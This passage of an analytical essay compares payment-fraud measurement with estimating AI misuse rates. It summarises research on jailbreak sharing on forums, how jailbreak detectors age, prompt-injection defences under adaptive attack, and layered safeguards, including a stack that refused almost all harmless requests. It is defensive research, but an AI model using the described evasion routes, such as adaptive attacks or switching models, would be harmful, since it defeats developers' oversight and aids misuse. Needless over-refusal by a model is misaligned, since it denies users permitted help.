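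Their explanation is that the detector picks payments for checking because they look fraudulent, so giving less weight to the payments most likely to be checked also gives less weight to the most informative frauds. They then replaced the investigators' verdicts with labels for payments drawn at random from those above €500, and this time reweighting improved the model. That sample was also skewed, but only by payment size, which was available to the model.

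AI developers face the same problem if they learn about failures mainly from conversations that a safeguard flagged. Reweighting those conversations won't produce a trustworthy failure rate for all traffic.

### Fraud moves between payment channels

When a bank strengthens one check, offenders may give up, or they may move to a weaker check, which is called displacement. Fraud at the stronger check would fall in both cases, so telling them apart requires the total fraud across all channels and an estimate of what that total would have been without the change.

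Europe's two big defences against payment fraud are chip cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, and strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), remote payments, mostly online, made up about 28% of the value of card payments in 2024 but 83% of the value of card fraud. The fraud rate was 0.091% for remote card payments and 0.007% for those made in person.

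This is consistent with chips having pushed criminals online, but it doesn't show them moving. Remote payments already accounted for 83% of card fraud in the first half of 2022, when the figures begin, so any large move must have come earlier. Honest customers have also moved online. The remote share of card spending rose from 22% in early 2022 to 28% in late 2024. At 2024 fraud rates, that change alone would raise the overall card fraud rate from about 0.025% to 0.031%. The actual rate rose from 0.026% to 0.031%, though it was slightly higher in between.

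Payment companies may skip strong authentication for some payments, such as small ones or those they rate as low-risk. EBA and ECB note that most kinds of exempt remote card payments have fraud rates above the overall card rate of 0.033%, and suggest that fraudsters may be targeting the exemptions. A fairer comparison is with the 0.091% rate for all remote card payments. Small exempt payments were only slightly worse than that, at 0.10% to 0.11%, so the evidence of targeting is weaker than it first appears. Even payments rated as low-risk, though, had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the average for remote payments. Either the ratings were poor, or skipping authentication cancelled out the benefit of choosing safer payments.

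Comparing fraud rates for payments with and without strong authentication has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how authentication changes the risk to a given payment. For cards used within the European Economic Area, the fraud rate is twice as high without authentication. For bank transfers, the rate is lower without it, because companies exempt the safest transfers from authentication, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

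The clearest recent change is in bank transfer fraud, where criminals increasingly persuade account holders to make the payment instead of getting past authentication. Between 2023 and 2024, this manipulation rose from 65% to 74% of the value of transfer fraud, while the total rose 24% to €2.5 billion. That implies that manipulation grew by roughly €540 million while all other transfer fraud fell by only about €60 million. Most of the growth in manipulation that year therefore added to existing fraud rather than replacing it, although other transfer fraud might have grown if authentication had been weaker.

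In a press release, the EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that manipulation needs other remedies. The totals don't show a net reduction. Reported fraud across all types of payment rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, while the overall rate stayed at about 0.002% of value. The rounding could hide a change in the rate, since anything from 0.0015% to 0.0025% rounds to the same figure.

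American data look worse. Fraud losses on debit cards from banks in the Federal Reserve's survey rose from 0.078% of value in 2011 to 0.176% in 2023, according to ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a summary by a trade group for community banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that fraud rates on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose both in shops and for remote payments between 2015 and 2021, as the country was switching to chip cards. If chips had simply pushed criminals online, the rate in shops should have fallen. Chips may still have reduced counterfeiting, because the rate for shops includes lost and stolen cards as well. Shopping habits also matter, since remote payments made up almost half of the value of debit payments by 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Average Value of Card-Not-Present Debit Transactions Dips, Fed Says*.

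### How knowledge of weak checks spread

Payment figures show where fraud happens, but not how offenders learn where to commit it. There is better evidence on this from the Paycheck Protection Program, an American pandemic programme that gave businesses $793 billion in forgivable loans between April 2020 and June 2021. Private lenders handled the applications, some more carefully than others, and the government later published details of individual loans.

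Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched these records for four main warning signs:

- a business that was missing from state registers or not properly registered
- several loans to one home address
- implausibly high pay per employee for the industry and area
- a very different number of employees reported to another relief programme

About 1.41 million loans, or 12%, had at least one of these signs. They were worth $64.2 billion, according to *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), given to a congressional committee. At ten large fintech lenders, which are online firms that rely on automated screening, more than 25% of loans were suspicious. Two other fintech firms, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of all. Fintech lenders made 32.5% of the loans but 60.9% of the suspicious ones, according to *PPP Background* by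 the American Bankers Association, which represents their competitors. A fintech loan was therefore just over three times as likely to be suspicious as a bank loan.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) reports that in April 2020 the median county had a suspicious-loan rate of 6.9% at fintech lenders and 6.1% at traditional ones. By May 2021 the rates were 28.7% and 10.0%. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the fintech rate rose from 7.7% to 27.9% in three months and was close to 50% by early 2021. The fintech share of all the programme's loans grew from under 5% in the first round to over 80% in May 2021.

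This makes weak slices hard to find before release. An evaluator who compared lenders in April 2020 would have found the two types about equally safe. A year later, one type had a failure rate four times as high and handled most of the traffic. The applicants had changed, so its checks may have been no worse than before.

Griffin and colleagues think friends told each other where and how to apply. They measured how closely postal districts were connected through Facebook friendships, and how much suspicious lending there was in the places each district was connected to. A district whose connections had one standard deviation more suspicious lending had about 1.07 standard deviations more suspicious loans per resident itself. Being physically near such places made no further difference. Among districts with identical rates in the first round, suspicious lending also grew much faster afterwards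 in those with strong ties to high-fraud areas.

They also identified 136 public social media groups that discussed relief programmes and matched over 17,600 members to loans. Members of groups whose language suggested they were promoting fraud had substantially higher rates of suspicious loans than members of more harmless groups. People also tended to use whichever fintech lender their group discussed most, but social ties did not predict who borrowed from the two largest traditional banks, where suspicious loans were rare. This is the best evidence that people were passing on the names of particular lenders.

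Friends resemble each other, so connected places might have had similar fraud rates even if nobody passed anything on. To test this, the researchers built a measure of demographic similarity. It predicted suspicious lending by itself but not once they accounted for friendships. The results were also much the same when they used only friendships between places at least 500 miles apart, which makes local advertising an unlikely explanation. Similarities that the data don't capture could still explain the pattern, and people who already intended to commit fraud may have gone looking for the groups.

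### Doubts about the warning signs

No single warning sign proves fraud, and Griffin accepts that some flagged loans were legitimate. The totals also depend on how suspicious loans are defined. An earlier draft, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), counted 1.8 million suspicious loans worth $76 billion, while a broader method in the later work gives $117.3 billion. The inspector general of the agency that ran the programme separately identified about $64 billion in potentially fraudulent loans. This gives the research some support, although the inspector general also relied on warning signs.

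Before the study came out, some fintech firms sent a letter attacking its data and methods and insisting that the researchers' university stop its release, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. Others argued that fintech lenders reached businesses that banks ignored. Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program* reports that over 90% of large banks' relief loans went to existing customers, compared with 30% of fintech loans. New customers are harder to check, and some honest ones, such as people who work from home, might be more likely to trigger a warning sign.

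Griffin's reply is that fintech loans were more suspicious for every type of borrower, even after adjusting for many features of the loan. Square and Intuit show that online lending can work, but they also had many existing customers, so their low rates don't settle whether the problem was careless screening or unfamiliar borrowers. (Griffin also runs a firm that investigates financial fraud.)

Court records can't establish which of the flagged loans were fraudulent either. By 2022, prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000 of them, and the government was forgiving over 90%. Relief loans also had no equivalent of a chargeback, because a fraudulent loan didn't appear on a victim's bank statement, so the warning signs had to serve as a proxy for confirmed fraud.

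### What AI developers could borrow from fraud teams

Misuse of a language model is more like relief loan fraud than card fraud, because there may be no victim who can report it. A user who gets forbidden instructions out of a model has no reason to report it, and anyone harmed later may never learn that a model was involved. A developer who wants to use a fraud team's methods must therefore label the failures itself, usually by having people or another model grade the outputs. Even banks can rely less on victims' reports as criminals turn to manipulating people into making payments themselves, because these victims may take a while to realise that they were defrauded.

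**Loss per unit of value.** Banks divide the money lost to fraud by the money customers spend, and this rate can fall while the share of payments that are fraudulent rises. Over three years, the value of instant bank transfers in much of the EU grew by 74% and the value of fraud in them by 59%, so fraud per euro fell by about 9%. But the number of transfers grew by 98% and the number of frauds by 175%, so the share of transfers that were fraudulent rose by about 39%. An AI developer would need a severity scale to weight failures by harm in a similar way, because a plain failure rate counts a rude reply and instructions for a weapon equally. Agreeing on that scale would be hard, and a few very severe cases could dominate the result.

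**Releasing some flagged cases at random.** A bank never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, but it can estimate the fraud rate among the less suspicious payments it flags by letting a small random share of them through. Suppose it flags 10,000 such payments and releases 200, and ten lead to chargebacks. Then about 5% of the 10,000 were probably fraudulent, give or take 3 percentage points, and blocking them all would have turned away about 9,500 honest customers. To learn this, the bank has to let the ten frauds through. It must choose the released payments at random for the same reason that reweighting worked only on randomly drawn labels.

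An AI developer can do this more safely by having the model produce the blocked answer for a grader without showing it to the user, if privacy rules allow it. The grader can then determine whether the answer was harmful, but not what the user would have done with it.

The developer also needs a random sample of conversations that no safeguard flagged, since these contain the failures that a bank's customers would report. In the running example, grading 10,000 random inputs would distinguish the true rate of 0.69% from the tested 0.30%, because the margin of error is about 0.16 points. That sample would not reveal steering users who sent only 0.02% of traffic, although they would still cause about 40 failures per million inputs.

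**Testing on later periods only.** Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested each day's model on the next day's payments. Splitting all the data at random would have let the model learn from frauds that happened after the payments it was tested on. The test also has to account for delays in labeling fraud, so a model for Monday may use only what the bank knew by Sunday night. For language models, this method requires dated inputs and a safeguard that stays fixed during the test. It matters because jailbreak detectors also become less accurate over time. But even next week's traffic shows how users respond to the current safeguard, not how they would respond to its replacement. The same problem undermined retraining in the Kenyan simulations.

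**Champion-challenger trials.** The current system, the champion, handles most traffic, and a proposed replacement, the challenger, handles a small random share. Meta's A/B tests of multicalibration were trials of this kind. Running the challenger silently on the same traffic is cheaper, but investigators then check only what the champion flags, so the results leave out frauds that only the challenger would have caught.

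For language models, the developer should assign each user to one version. If each request went to a random version, someone whom the champion refused could try again and reach the challenger, as a rejected borrower might go to the next bank. Graders should not know which version produced an answer. The challenger may still look better than it is, because few people will have looked for its weak spots while it handles only a small part of the traffic.

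## Observation: how jailbreaks are shared and how detectors age

Relief-loan fraud spread partly because people told their friends which lenders to try. Some users of AI models have shared jailbreaks in much the same way, often on public forums where researchers could collect them. The best records come from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, so the models and prompts in them are long out of date. But they still help show how jailbreaks spread and how quickly a safeguard trained on old ones stops catching new ones.

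### Forums in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on Discord (a chat service with invitation-only groups), three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The study classed 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly based on tags that users had given them. This figure doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are among the prompts people send to chatbots, because it covers only prompts that people posted, some of them on forums devoted to jailbreaking.

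Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account shared 36 over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to newer models.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which are clusters of prompts with similar wording. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. In each of these small clusters, an average of two accounts posted the prompts to two sources over 42 days. The 11 largest clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people kept spreading the prompts that worked, which is plausible, although a cluster with more postings will usually span a longer period anyway. These durations run from the first posting of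 any variant to the last, so they don't show how long a particular prompt worked or how long people kept using it.

Jailbreaks generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, websites were the main place to share them, and more than three quarters of new jailbreaks came from there.

### What public collections miss

One cluster of jailbreak prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found that members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

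The researchers found this group's server through a public directory, where they looked at the 20 largest servers that matched the word "ChatGPT". This search excluded smaller and unlisted groups, which are the most likely to value secrecy, and reweighting the public prompts cannot correct for their absence.

Even among public prompts, the sample is skewed in two directions. People tend to post prompts that worked, so a collection makes the typical attempt look more successful than it is. But developers can also read the forums, and famous prompts are the easiest to block, so a collection made up mostly of famous prompts will make a patched model look safer than it is against someone who knows an obscure one.

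An update to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 shows the second effect. Shen and colleagues asked the model questions that OpenAI's rules forbade it to answer, using 55 jailbreak prompts from the largest clusters and 129 from the rest.

| Questions asked with | Answered, March 2023 version | Answered, November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.6% |
| Prompts from the largest clusters | 68.5% | 10.3% |
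| Prompts from smaller clusters | 64.4% | 16.2% |

The less popular prompts were slightly weaker than the popular ones before the update and stronger after it. The best of them still worked 86.7% of the time after the update, compared with 47.7% for the best of the popular ones. The best of 129 prompts will tend to beat the best of 55 by luck alone, but the less popular prompts also worked more often on average. The first row shows that a test using only plain questions would have missed the improvement completely.

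### Making a jailbreak without copying one

Forum posts can't show whether people depend on them to write jailbreaks. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, which it would refuse to do if asked directly. All of them had used ChatGPT before, and half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could make as many or as few attempts as they liked, and the researchers graded GPT-3.5's answers by hand for detail.

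Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking, which never worked. Novices often succeeded later with prompts of their own, though some never did. The self-rated experts succeeded more often and got more detailed answers.

Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that people can manage without such help. That seems right, since many did, but a comparison of two groups of 46 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, and newer models may help more.

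Forty-one of the experts imitated jailbreaks that were already circulating, whereas the novices' prompts were more varied. A detector trained on forum posts should therefore be best at catching people who copy existing jailbreaks. The study used a single, fairly mild request and a 2023 model, so we can't infer from it how hard it would be for an ordinary person to get help with a serious crime from a current model.

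### How common the attempts are

Yu's participants were paid to try. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024 about what they do unprompted. Of 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly, 231 said they had tried to get it to produce something it had refused, and about half of those had tried several times. Slightly more than half gave each of three reasons: fun, testing the chatbot's limits, and wanting specific information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. The survey relies on respondents' memory and honesty, and it doesn't separate harmful purposes from harmless ones.

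Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, counted conversations instead of people, using 2.2 million logged conversations from six public collections. They used toxicity scores from software, and counted a failed jailbreak when the user's text was toxic and the model's was not (3.3% of conversations), and a successful one when both were toxic (1.6%). This definition deliberately ignores intent, so it counts a user and a chatbot merely swearing at each other as a successful jailbreak and misses polite requests for weapon instructions.

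In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower definition, counting only universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. They wanted ordinary prompts from WildChat, one of the same six collections, so they had to remove any jailbreaks. They ran about 19,700 prompts through a model, used software to flag the harmful answers, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced them. Only 54 contained a universal jailbreak.

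| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Weekly chatbot users who had ever tried to get a refused answer (Grosse and Ebert) | 28% of those who answered |
| Conversations in which the user's text was toxic (Creo and colleagues) | 5.0% |
| Prompts containing a universal jailbreak that a person confirmed (Piet and colleagues) | 0.3% |

The choice affects the predicted failure rate. In the running example, suppose that all the extra attempts fall in the weak slice. If they make up 5% of traffic, the failure rate rises from 0.30% to 1.28%. If they make up 0.3%, it rises to about 0.36%. Neither traffic share is a good estimate of deliberate steering. The 5% share includes many people who aren't trying to defeat a safeguard, and the 0.3% share leaves out jailbreaks written for a single request and those that failed against the model the researchers used.

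Logs have some problems that better labels would not solve. A log records what someone typed, but usually not why, or what they did with the answer. One person with five accounts can look like five people. Public logs come from services whose conversations researchers later published, so anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to use a different service.

Developers can see more of their own traffic, but they tend to publish cases rather than rates. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to work out what share of its traffic is malicious.

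The sources also disagree about whether attacks are escalating. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is no endless arms race. In the one collection with a long series of dates, they found that users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, while the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, by measures such as vocabulary and predictability. But Shen and colleagues found that forum jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts and grew longer over the year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

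Both could be right, since forums show the work of a few committed authors while logs cover all users. But the logs are weak evidence against escalation, because selecting conversations by toxic language will drop the best-disguised attempts, where we would expect the extra complexity.

### A detector trained on one month of data

A jailbreak detector screens each prompt before it reaches the model. It can fail by letting a jailbreak through (a miss) or by stopping an ordinary prompt (a false alarm). Piet and colleagues built a collection of dated prompts to measure how quickly such a detector goes out of date. It contains 19,650 benign prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023.

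About 900 of the jailbreaks came from data that Shen and colleagues collected. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 distinct entries labelled as jailbreaks and found that only about a third were universal. Many of the others were long stories written to get one kind of explicit content.

The other 3,000 are simulated, because nobody had records of how often people used each jailbreak. The researchers instead used votes from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks. Each draw had a 50% chance of imitating a novice, who picks a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, and otherwise imitated an experienced user, who picks in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. The researchers then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

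The simulation therefore weights traffic by popularity, but votes are only a rough guide to use, because someone who uses a jailbreak a hundred times still has one vote. The simulation also introduces each jailbreak on the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the time when only a few early users had it. The 3,000 draws come from just 76 distinct jailbreaks, or about 39 copies of each. A detector that has learned to recognise one will probably catch most of its copies, so the results depend on far fewer separate attacks than 3,000.

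The detector was a small language model that the researchers trained on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The detector hadn't changed, but the traffic had shifted towards newer jailbreaks, including some that didn't exist in the first month.

Even after the 27-fold increase, the old detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks, which suggests that most new ones resembled earlier ones. But the detector didn't exist in 2023, so the people writing jailbreaks then were responding to the safeguards in ChatGPT and similar products. Piet and colleagues state that they assume attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The 5.5% miss rate therefore measures ordinary ageing, and a detector that users could probe for weak spots would probably do worse.

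### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector regularly, but paying people to label every new prompt would cost too much, so Piet and colleagues had the detector label them. Each week, the current version classified the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. They then trained the following week's version.

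For a fair comparison, each detector was set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of benign prompts. The detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the self-trained one missed 0.3%. A detector trained with human labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%. If a million prompts included 3,000 jailbreaks, each detector would stop about 1,000 benign prompts by mistake, but the one that was never retrained would miss around 126 jailbreaks and the self-trained one around 9.

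Self-training works when jailbreaks change slowly. This week's variants look enough like last week's for the detector to label them correctly, and training on those labels prepares it for the next variants. If the detector starts with too little data, or waits too long between updates, it makes more labeling mistakes and then trains on the wrong labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false-alarm rate.

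| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Missed, own labels | Missed, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 3.7% | 0.3% |

A detector that was never retrained missed 2.0%, so the last three self-trained versions did no better. The researchers ran most of these variations only once, so the gap between 2.0% and 2.5% could be chance. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%, however, weekly self-training helped the detector that started with one week of data. With human labels, misses stayed near 0.2% in every case, so the deterioration comes from the detector's own labels.

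Retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about, to save money, raised its miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%.

### Attacks that look nothing like the old ones

If a self-trained detector mistakes a new kind of jailbreak for an ordinary prompt, it adds that mistake to its own training data. No one corrects the error, whereas a cardholder may later tell a bank about a fraud it missed.

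Piet and colleagues also tried two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from their data. Of the attacks that produced a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 14% in one family and 10% in the other. They had left such attacks out of the main test because these were rarer than handwritten ones and needed more expertise. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2023, but is less safe now that AI agents can do much of the work.

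Their alternative, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does instead of how it is written. When a model gives a harmful answer, a second model separates the request from the text around it. The system then combines the surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak.

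This method caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks in the two new families. On the 2023 data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. It is slower and less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for people to check. But it acts only after a model has produced a harmful answer, and it isn't designed to find a jailbreak that works for just one request.

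### Choosing the model as well as the input

Users can also take the same request to a different model. In 2023 most jailbreak authors targeted the market leader. On FlowGPT, one of the websites that Shen and colleagues studied, about 90% of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. According to Yu and colleagues, open models, which anyone can download and run, had weaker safeguards at that time, but attackers might still have preferred commercial models. Open models usually gave worse answers, and the larger ones needed at least 100 to 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

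Changing models could still do more than changing the prompt. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when they were asked plainly and 52% when they came with a jailbreak. Dolly, a small open model, answered 77% of the plain questions, so a user willing to accept its weaker answers didn't need a jailbreak.

By late 2026, attackers no longer had to give up as much. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), addresses attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen such attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These resellers sell access to a company's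 model without its permission. If the company closes one account, a reseller may open another. One account can also carry requests from many buyers, which would make it harder for the company to identify who is directing the model.

The NCSC's evidence shows attackers choosing models for their price and availability. It doesn't give a rate, because it consists of incidents that organisations reported. The agency also says the new tools are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of these attacks than of others.

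Anthropic's report is harder to interpret. The misuse it describes involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). Attackers may have avoided these two models because of stronger safeguards or higher prices, had less access to them, or misused them without Anthropic noticing.

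When users can choose among models, one developer's safeguards affect another developer's failure rate. Suppose two models have the same weak slice and the same number of ordinary users, but steering users make up 2% of the first model's traffic and none of the second's. Their failure rates in use are 0.69% and 0.30%. If the first developer starts suspending accounts and all the steering users move to the second model, the two rates swap, although neither model has changed and the total number of failures stays the same. As with displaced payment fraud, the first developer would see only the improvement in its logs.

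## Controlled tests: fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and paid contests

The people who used the system protected by the jailbreak detector in the previous section had never heard of the detector. To learn how well a safeguard works against people trying to beat it, researchers need a controlled test. The kind that takes the least work is a fixed attack test, which uses inputs written before the defence and without regard to it. An adaptive attack test instead uses a person or program that sees how the defence responds and changes the inputs accordingly.

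### The same defences under both kinds of test

AI agents read web pages, emails and files while they work, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material, a technique called prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its fixed test had 420 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's, and an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

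For each defence, the researchers used the success rate of the most effective attack. On Qwen3-4B, this rate averaged 21.7% across the seven defences in the fixed test and 41.8% when attackers could adapt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues (2025) had already shown that adaptive attacks can overturn the results of fixed tests of jailbreak defences.

Part of this rise comes from the choice of test cases rather than from adapting to a defence. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases per model, all chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The best attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B without any defence also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. Reporting the best of six attacks on 40 cases can also overstate the success rate (the winner's curse), since a single lucky case adds 2.5 points.

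The table shows the average success rate across all the attacks, which avoids the winner's curse and makes the comparison fairer.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Average of the seven | 12.9% | 23.9% | 6.2% | 12.6% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
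| RETA (He and colleagues' own) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

With no defence, fixed and adaptive attacks did about equally well, so the harder cases and extra attempts made little difference overall. But the defences were much less effective against adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, they cut the success rate by about 60% in the fixed test but by only a quarter in the adaptive test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction fell from about half to a tenth.

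PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, had the lowest average of the seven in the fixed tests on both models and the highest under adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign, which retrains the model itself, was only 0.2 points behind PIGuard in the fixed tests, but the two were 21 points apart under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B.

RETA held up much better, perhaps because He and colleagues trained it on attacks from an automated attacker that they rewarded for variety. In a pilot without that reward, training on an adaptive attacker's successes raised the success rate of one unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. But under adaptive attack, RETA's Qwen3-4B agent completed the user's own task less often than MetaSecAlign's, in 55.8% of cases compared with 69.2%.

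### When a fixed test picks the wrong defence

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to respond to a prompt that contains an attack as if the attack weren't there. Output training teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer it normally gives to the clean prompt, which is the same prompt without the attack. Activation training makes the model's internal state just before it responds match its state on the clean prompt.

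The table shows attack success rates for prompt injection on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The fixed-attack rows give the share of attempts that succeeded. The adaptive row gives the share of 108 tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

| Test | No defence | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: Open-Prompt-Injection | 41.3% | 4.4% | 29.6% |
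| Fixed: AlpacaFarm | 80.3% | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed: SEP | 73.2% | 14.7% | 21.7% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |

Output training came out ahead on all three fixed tests but behind on the adaptive one. The 95% intervals for the two adaptive results, 48% to 66% and 28% to 46%, do not overlap, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

The rise from the fixed rows to the adaptive row is harder to interpret, because eight attempts are more likely to succeed at least once than one attempt is, even if the attacker learns nothing. If the eight were independent, a 57.4% chance of at least one success would mean only about a 10% chance per attempt, which is lower than output training's result on AlpacaFarm. The comparison between the two methods doesn't have this problem, since both were tested with the same number of attempts.

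Results on other models varied. On Qwen3-8B, the two methods scored within 2 points of each other in the fixed tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded on 94.4% of tasks after output training and 59.3% after activation training. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods let through at most about 7% of fixed attacks but failed on at least 96% of tasks under adaptive attack. Output training did better against the adaptive attacker on Phi-4-reasoning, but this is not a useful example of safety because the training also cut the model's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

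An adaptive test can also be too easy. Shah and colleagues ran separate tests with jailbreaks that gave an adaptive attacker up to 40 attempts at each harmful request. Against GPT-OSS-20B with activation training, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 1% of requests, while fixed attacks succeeded on 4.5%. The difference could be due to chance, but a real attacker who can adapt can also reuse old attacks, so the true adaptive rate can't be lower than the fixed rate. Testers should run both kinds of test and count a request as answered if either kind of attack succeeds.

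### Whether layered safeguards fail together

Developers often put several safeguards around one model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. More generally, if the safeguards see the same inputs, fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and have failures with correlation ρ, then:

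share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The last term is the covariance of the two failures, which plays the same role as the covariance in the identity for safety rates. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, then 6.4% of attacks get past both safeguards, compared with 1% when they are uncorrelated.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured such correlations for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs, and recorded which requests got through. One safeguard, a guard model trained to classify prompts and answers, blocked nearly everything. Pairwise correlations among the other six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

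The safeguards' failures were far from independent, but the experiment gives no reason to blame particular combinations of safeguards. When the researchers attacked the *undefended* model repeatedly, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

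Each safeguard in those tests faced attacks tailored to it, so the results describe requests rather than individual prompts. A deployed stack puts a single prompt through all its safeguards, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested each one on the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven let at least 770 of them through unchanged, and the user got the model's own answer. Adding more layers like these to a stack would give almost no extra protection.

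Finally, they attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the guard model, the other six together let 57.3% of attacks succeed, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone and 74% for the undefended model. A developer who combined the individual results would have expected 47.3%, the share of attacks that had succeeded against every one of the six in separate tests. With the guard model included, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 3% for the guard model alone.

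Individual tests also understated how often the full stack would refuse harmless requests. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 such requests. The seven safeguards, tested one at a time, refused 60 between them, but the full stack refused 83. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398. Alotaibi and Ahmed used small, old models and a stack of their own design, so these figures won't carry over to current commercial systems. But they are a good reason to test a whole stack on both harmful and harmless requests.

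### A larger budget is not always a stronger attack

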